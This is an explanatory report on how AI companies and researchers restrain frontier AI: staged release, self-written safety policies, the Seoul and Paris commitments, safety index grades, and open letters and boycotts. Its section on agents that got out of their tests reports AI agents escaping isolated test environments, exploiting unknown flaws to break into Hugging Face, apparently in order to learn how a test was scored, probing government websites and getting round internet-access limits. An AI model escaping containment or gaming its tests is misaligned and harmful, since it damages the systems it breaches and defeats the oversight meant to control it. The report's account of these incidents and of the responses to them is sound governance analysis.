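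In 2019 OpenAI was deciding whether to let anyone download GPT-2, a release it could never have undone. Mythos Preview and Astra, by contrast, run on servers that the companies control, so the companies can change who uses the models and for what. Delay can also be especially useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can patch the flaws that a model finds before attackers get a similar model. This works only if defenders have access to the model and can write and install patches as fast as it finds flaws.

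Some developers of biological models have left data out of training instead of withholding the model. The Arc Institute and its collaborators trained Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, on genomes from all domains of life, but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They found that the model performed poorly on those viruses. They could then publish the weights, which let other scientists check and use the rest of their work. Leaving data out makes misuse harder, but a skilled team could still gather the missing data and train the model further.

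This restraint works only for a limited time, because other developers publish open-weight models that catch up. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived around July 2026. However, the lag varies between models, and the estimate is for general capability, so the lag could easily be longer for a specialised skill such as finding software flaws. Once people can download an equivalent model, they can run it without the original company's filters and account checks.

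Three months could be long enough to patch the most important flaws in widely used software, if the people who maintain it get early access. It is far too short to change how people verify who is calling them, or to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The useful length of a delay therefore depends on which defence is being prepared, as well as on the competition.

### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

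In the 1930s, Leo Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction so that he could control how people used it, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. British physicists suspected him of wanting money. It is more reasonable to suspect AI companies of this, because secrecy protects their products from competitors. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* warns that a company could claim to be acting responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property.

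A company may have mixed motives for restricting a model, but giving up something valuable to do so is some evidence of caution. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably have earned more by selling unrestricted access to Mythos Preview and Astra, so commercial secrecy alone does not explain the restrictions. This evidence is weaker if a company keeps using the model to speed up its own research, because it then gains an advantage over its rivals. Withholding the weights is hardly evidence of caution, since a company that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to keep them private.

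It also helps if a company says in advance what would end the restriction. The Partnership on AI suggests fixing a release date, naming an event that would trigger release, or setting a date to reconsider. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again within six months. It did so, and released the full model in November, which suggests that it was not protecting a trade secret. A company that withholds research out of caution should also be willing to publish the harmless parts, such as test results and safety methods.

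Outsiders cannot judge a model well if the company decides who may examine it. Testers may soften their criticism for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board would protect testers who report unflattering results, but the company would first have to agree to let it control access.

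## Safety policies that AI companies set for themselves

When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was applying a safety policy that it had written itself. Such a policy sets a threshold for each dangerous capability the company tests for, and commits the company to a response if a model crosses it. The response might be tighter security, filters on what the model will answer, a delayed release or a halt to training. By deciding on the response in advance, the company avoids arguing about it when a valuable new model is ready to launch.

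### From a test to a decision

Anthropic followed this procedure before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy used "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules, models of the time had to meet level 2, and models with higher-risk capabilities had to meet level 3. One threshold for level 3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

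In one test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to its system card for Claude 4, participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model.

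Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the level 3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic therefore added the safeguards before the launch. Filters checked conversations for a narrow range of weapons-related help, and new security controls included a limit on how fast data could leave the servers holding the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at level 2.

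The policy did roughly what it was supposed to do, but a lot depended on judgement. The threshold was the phrase "significantly help", and Anthropic decided what test result would count as significant, ran or commissioned the tests, and made the final decision without needing anyone outside the company to agree. It chose the cautious reading when its safeguards were ready and it could launch anyway. A policy is much harder to follow when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards exist.

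### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and wanted the approach to be "exportable" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The first version barred OpenAI from developing a model further if the model's risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024.

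Later that month, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

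That is an unusually firm promise for competitors to make together. But each company set its own thresholds, and the text included no penalty for missing the deadline or breaking the promise. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that each publish a full safety framework. On the four levels of adoption, every signatory declared the Seoul commitments, but some never made them formal.

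### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training any model that reached a particular threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

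Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) relies more on disclosure than earlier versions did. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It says it may redact sensitive details from these reports and aims to have credible outsiders review them. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

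The change has some merit. Anthropic's old pledge already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. If the company had already decided that it would not stop alone, it was more honest to say so. Outsiders can also learn more from a detailed risk report than from a statement that a model is below a threshold.

But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt mainly because competitors might get ahead. An exception for close competition therefore removes most of the restraint. Three companies besides Anthropic (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary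 system began to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws while looking for answers to a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did its own investigation and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, groups the cases together as escapes from internal testing. In September OpenAI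 disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

After these incidents, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy, for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version of the policy, a Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the level below, "High", and also during development for Critical models. It therefore stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls.

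On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began releasing the restricted version to selected customers. The rating changed how OpenAI handled Astra but did not prevent the launch, because OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews such decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants it to give up that power.

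### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in September.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
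|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, for its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
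| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company linked it to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, and the Associated Press to the earlier probing of government websites. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. OpenAI must have resumed at least part of its work within about two months, because Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was discussing the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

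These pauses are the strongest evidence that AI companies will sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. The companies paused identifiable work, and OpenAI later said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

Still, most of the pauses followed an incident or a failed test. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has good reason to stop even if it cares little about long-term risk, because it could face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and outsiders had to take its word for what had stopped.

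The order of events is also a problem for the policies. A company is supposed to act when its model reaches a threshold, before the model does harm. The controls on Astra in August fit that description, but the agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of precaution, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. But the delay is short, and Anthropic could end it after six weeks without showing anyone that the risk had fallen.

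### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown for months before it delayed its own model. In June it asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that set out three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

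Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. After reading the later public version, Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The November delay suggests that this was slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic did slow down alone, though only by weeks and without committing to do so again.

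Evaluators embedded in a company could fix a weakness in outside testing. Companies normally give outside testers access to a model for a limited time before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this testing is of limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them. Embedded evaluators might see how staff use a model before its release, which is where the risks of automated research would appear first. They might also learn about an escaped agent without waiting for the company to announce it.

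Neither company's pledge gave evaluators a veto, so they might see a problem without being able to stop it. To criticise a company without fear of losing access, they would also need a guaranteed term and the right to publish without its approval.

The pledge has had some results. By November OpenAI had brought in evaluators, whom Zvi described as only "somewhat embedded". Anthropic repeated its commitment in its prospectus. The companies had also discussed auditing each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). Competitors would understand each other's work unusually well, but they would have reasons to exaggerate a rival's problems or go easy on each other.

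Coordinating the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. According to Zvi, OpenAI published figures in late November on how its pre-training had improved over time and proposed that other companies do the same. The figures measure perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies already track perplexity, but it would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, and companies could compare their results fairly only if they used the same text.

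### Agreements signed with governments

On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The auditor and committee could help prevent executives from quietly ignoring their company's own policy. But the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

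The Paris Call for AI Safety, dated 9 November, was signed at the end of a meeting that President Macron held in Paris and online. About 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others took part, including executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which is based on a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office. The seven companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Libnanews (2026).

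The developers promised to disclose the known risks of their advanced models, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to shut them off. The developers, governments and researchers also agreed to develop a common approach to evaluation, covering misuse and loss of control, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and they also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

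The repository would be useful, because test results mean much more when outsiders can compare them across companies. The whistleblower channels could make it easier to find out if a company is breaking its own rules. But Libnanews points out that the Élysée's statement gives no timetable or penalties. The Paris text, as the Élysée describes it, is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one way. The companies promised to have a way to switch a model off, whereas the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 not to develop a model at all if they could not control its risks.

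### Outsiders grade the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. Some companies may have had good security that they did not disclose, but nobody outside those companies could rely on it.

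The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a company survey. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven experts graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

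The table combines the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades with the scores from its *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Safety frameworks" covers the companies' safety policies, and "existential safety" covers their preparation for extreme risks such as loss of control.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
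| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The companies did worst on existential safety, where the reviewers called their efforts "entirely inadequate". The reviewers also found that the safety policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds were in effect not binding.

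The index usefully summarizes expert opinion, but it does not measure how safe the companies are. It relies heavily on what they publish, so a company can improve its grade by writing better documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind reflects a consensus or one strict reviewer. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. This gives companies an excuse to ignore the reviewers' judgments, though it doesn't make those judgments wrong.

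An overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 in a year in which the company dropped its pledge to pause. The reviewers urged Anthropic to restore the pledge, but its transparency and other work seem to have offset the loss in its score. The grades are also based on evidence from before the incidents and pauses that began in July, so they don't reflect how the policies performed when something went wrong.

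### A promise the company can rewrite

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and by July it had reached version 3.4. Some revisions are reasonable, because tests that are never updated soon test for the wrong things. But a company has the strongest motive to loosen a rule when the rule is about to apply.

One reply is that a published promise leaves a record. The Future of Life Institute could document the companies' retreat on pauses because their earlier pledges were in writing. Employees can quote the policy to their managers, and journalists can ask whether a model has crossed a published threshold. Companies have also started to release unflattering figures. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety work in a sample week in July.

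Another reply is that legislators can use the policies as templates, so they do not have to invent a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities if several companies have already tried one. Some laws now go further than the companies did, including an Illinois law that requires outside audits, discussed in CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls*. Laws also influence the policies. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller policies as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so some apparent self-governance may be preparation for legal requirements.

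Both replies are right, but they are better evidence that the promises help outsiders than that they restrain the company. Evidence of a broken promise matters only if someone can act on it, and the main penalty Anthropic faced for rewriting its policy in February was criticism. When company policies become templates for laws, the laws can also inherit their faults. A statute that requires companies to follow their own policies, for example, gives them a reason to write vaguer ones.

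Anthropic may soon seriously test the objection. In March 2025, its policy called for new security protections before the release of any model that could fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work or speed up AI development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In an amended share prospectus in November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its policy's current definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Zvi.

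UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold but was still evaluating the data. The company admitted that it had not always recognised such acceleration promptly and might miss it again. It did not expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

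This is a better disclosure than a blog post would be, because US companies can be liable to investors for materially misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to describe the threshold accurately, but not to stop when it reaches it. The company is also considering another update to its policy, which it says would preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Outsiders will be able to compare the new wording with the old, but Anthropic can adopt it without their consent.

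## Open letters and refusals to work by AI researchers

Researchers who have no say over an institution's policy can still pressure it by acting together. Some refuse to work or cooperate with it until it changes course. Others keep working but sign open letters asking companies or governments to act. In 2018, researchers used a boycott, a petition and resignations to win quick concessions from a South Korean university and from Google. Later open letters with more signatures have achieved less.

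### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for an assurance about autonomous weapons but did not get one. On 4 April he and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

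The president, Sung-Chul Shin, made the promise almost immediately, in nearly the same words, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April. Their demand was specific and one person could grant it, and they were threatening to withhold something a research university needs.

The signatories had also asked for something KAIST could easily agree to. Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. If he was right, the boycott did not change what the centre worked on. The signatories had no way to check, because they had settled for a promise without inspections. The boycott got KAIST to declare a norm, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

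### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects, such as vehicles, in drone footage. When Google employees learned that their company was helping with it, they wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April 2018. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

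On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would continue other work with the military. The employees therefore got most of their first demand, although Google served out the contract instead of cancelling it. They also got part of their second demand.

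In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, although it also lacked some of the required certifications. The withdrawal is much better evidence of a norm in practice than anything KAIST did.

In February 2025, however, Google deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then the company had become less tolerant of protest, dismissing dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Still, the pledges lasted more than six years, much longer than Anthropic's pledge to pause.

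Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Employees who refuse work can change what their own employer does, but they have little influence over a competitor willing to take it. This limit matters less to someone who only wants to avoid helping to build weapons than to someone who wants nobody to build them. People worried about loss of control likewise need every company to hold back, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if another company trains it.

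### Protection for employees who speak out

Employees can organise a protest only if they can tell each other, and sometimes the public, what is wrong. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All the current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

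The letter's thirteen signatories had reason to be careful. The previous month, Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign that promise when he left. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox's report.

The letter's authors argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were legal. They asked AI companies for four things:

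- an end to agreements that stop people criticising a company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other routes have failed

They have since got part of what they asked for. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, but in the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its safety index had published a full whistleblowing policy. Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety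 risks, so it would leave out most engineers, and it does not protect people who take their concerns to the press.

Some of the bluntest warnings come from former employees of AI companies. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes a viral post in which Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed that employees of these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Current employees may agree with Coxon but keep quiet, or they may disagree with him. Outsiders can't easily tell which unless those who speak have secure protection.

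### Three letters asking others to act

Three later letters on advanced AI ask for quite different things:

| Letter | Who signed | Request | Addressee | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | No leading laboratory announced such a pause |
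| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies at launch, later 1,386 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | US government | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no known agreement on pacing |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Scientists from 34 countries, 499 by 19 October | Cut models with hacking abilities off from outside networks by default; create an international body; report failures to it | Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models; governments | No known international body |

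The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. Its request was specific enough that anyone could see whether companies had complied. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* concludes that the letter "pretty much did nothing".

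Some heads of AI companies have been more willing to sign a statement about AI's dangers than one that would stop their own work. TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* notes that the most powerful people at AI companies did not sign the pause letter, and that many critics thought a pause was implausible. Two months after the letter, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025, Altman and Amodei were again missing from the signatories when a statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

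Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support the development of "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow down later. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

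They did not specify the tools. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made tentative proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. They define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, and suggest that the United States could start with its own companies and seek international agreement afterwards. They argue that this would also slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could imitate would be less advanced and there would be fewer secrets to steal. OpenAI took a small step towards a technical tool in November, when it proposed tracking progress by perplexity. Zvi mentions this proposal in *AI #197*, along with a second essay by Amodei on what legislation should include.

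Governments have done less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks by November. At their November meeting, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also has little to do with the speed of research inside companies. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which comes close to refusing what the signatories want. The letter may have contributed to the talks, but the two governments had other reasons to hold them, including the break-ins.

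The October letter deals with the break-ins more directly. Press counts of its signatories differ, probably because people kept adding their names. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports "more than 200", a dpa-AFX report gives 463, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) gives 499 as of 19 October.

The scientists recommended that organisations immediately adopt strong containment for models that can carry out cyberattacks, starting by "air gapping" them (cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks). They also wanted an international body to then set standards for giving such models safer access to the outside world. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record the failures and eventually make them public.

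Air gapping makes a model less useful if its job is to browse the web or repair software on a customer's servers, so the scientists treat it as a starting point. For models that stay connected, they want organisations to consider how poorly anyone can predict each model's behaviour when deciding what it may do.

Canada's AI minister had already suggested an international board to handle testing, releases and incident reports, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). The Paris Call in November covered part of this, since its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results. But a company can publish those results without disclosing that a model escaped during a test.

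### What the signatories expect from norms

Some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could slow their own companies without asking a government. Their appeal to Washington suggests they don't trust a norm of restraint to hold when one company sees a chance to get ahead.

They may still think that norms are useful and that their rivals are sincere. A chief executive might believe that every competitor would like to slow down and still want proof that they had, especially from those in another country. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

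The October signatories argued more explicitly that voluntary commitments by the industry are not enough, CNA reports. Yet companies could follow their first recommendation immediately, without any new law. Like Paul Berg's group in 1974, the scientists wanted developers to restrain themselves at first and an institution to take over later. But Berg's group could appeal to NIH, which funded most of the work and was willing to act.

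The 2026 letters also lack the commitment to refuse work that gave the 2018 campaigns their force. A few hundred of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories could cause serious trouble for their employers by jointly declining to work on automated AI research. Because they work at several companies, they might also avoid handing the lead to a rival. However, they would risk very well-paid jobs, and colleagues who disagreed could continue the work without them.

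Refusals to work will probably also become less powerful as AI automates more research. Google needed its engineers in 2018, but a company whose AI agents do most of the research would depend less on its staff. Employees who want to use this leverage therefore have a reason to do so early.

### Whether signatures are cheap

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees took little risk in signing it. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report on the letter, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The anonymous OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 took a greater risk, so their thirteen signatures may be stronger evidence of conviction than a thousand given with an employer's approval.

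Schulman gave one reason why even a signature that requires little of the signer can be useful. He signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that people believe this and know that others do too. A researcher who privately worries about automated research may say nothing for fear of looking eccentric, and a politician may assume that only outsiders are worried. That fear and that assumption are harder to maintain after the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta have signed the same document.

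In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi similarly argues that even readers who reject the letter's request should notice that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are frightened by it. The letter is fairly good evidence of that expectation and fear, but weaker evidence that the signatories would give up anything to prevent the speedup.

### Whether the letters exaggerate agreement

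The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reviews some of their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. By contrast, Leo Gao, another signatory from OpenAI, writes on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

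Zvi explains how the letter's wording brought the signatories together. They call for preparation and leave the decision to slow down for later, avoid words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and do not spell out the threat to human survival. He considers this a strength, and it did produce an impressive list of names. But readers can easily think the signatories endorsed more than they did. CNN began its report by saying that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development, which they had not done.

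The organisers can fairly reply that they published the disagreements next to the names, but the agreement is still narrow and could end as soon as a government proposed a particular policy tool. The 1975 Asilomar conference was more useful in this respect because the biologists had to argue, before voting, over which experiments needed which safeguards.

### Whether the letters serve large companies

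Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the October letter. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he worries that large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. LeCun has a stake in this because he left Meta and founded a competitor, AMI Labs, but his concern is reasonable. Business Standard reports that some of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories also warn against favouring a handful of large companies.

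Whether a rule helps the leading companies depends on how governments write it. A limit on the most capable models would bind those companies first and give others time to catch up, whereas expensive licences or audits would be easier for large companies to afford. Air gapping would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, because nobody can keep a model off the internet once anyone can download it. A strict version of the October proposal could therefore favour companies that sell access to models on their own servers, even though the letter came from scientists.

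*Pacing the Frontier* isn't specific enough to show which kind of rule its signatories want. They include people at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project. This makes it less likely that the letter was simply a plan by the market leaders, but it does not guarantee that the resulting rules would be fair to newcomers.

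### LeCun's view of the break-ins

LeCun also thinks the signatories misread the incidents. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable", that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents had done exactly what people asked. In Seoul on 12 October, the day before the containment letter appeared, he rejected calls to slow AI development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity. He expects progress to be gradual and believes developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

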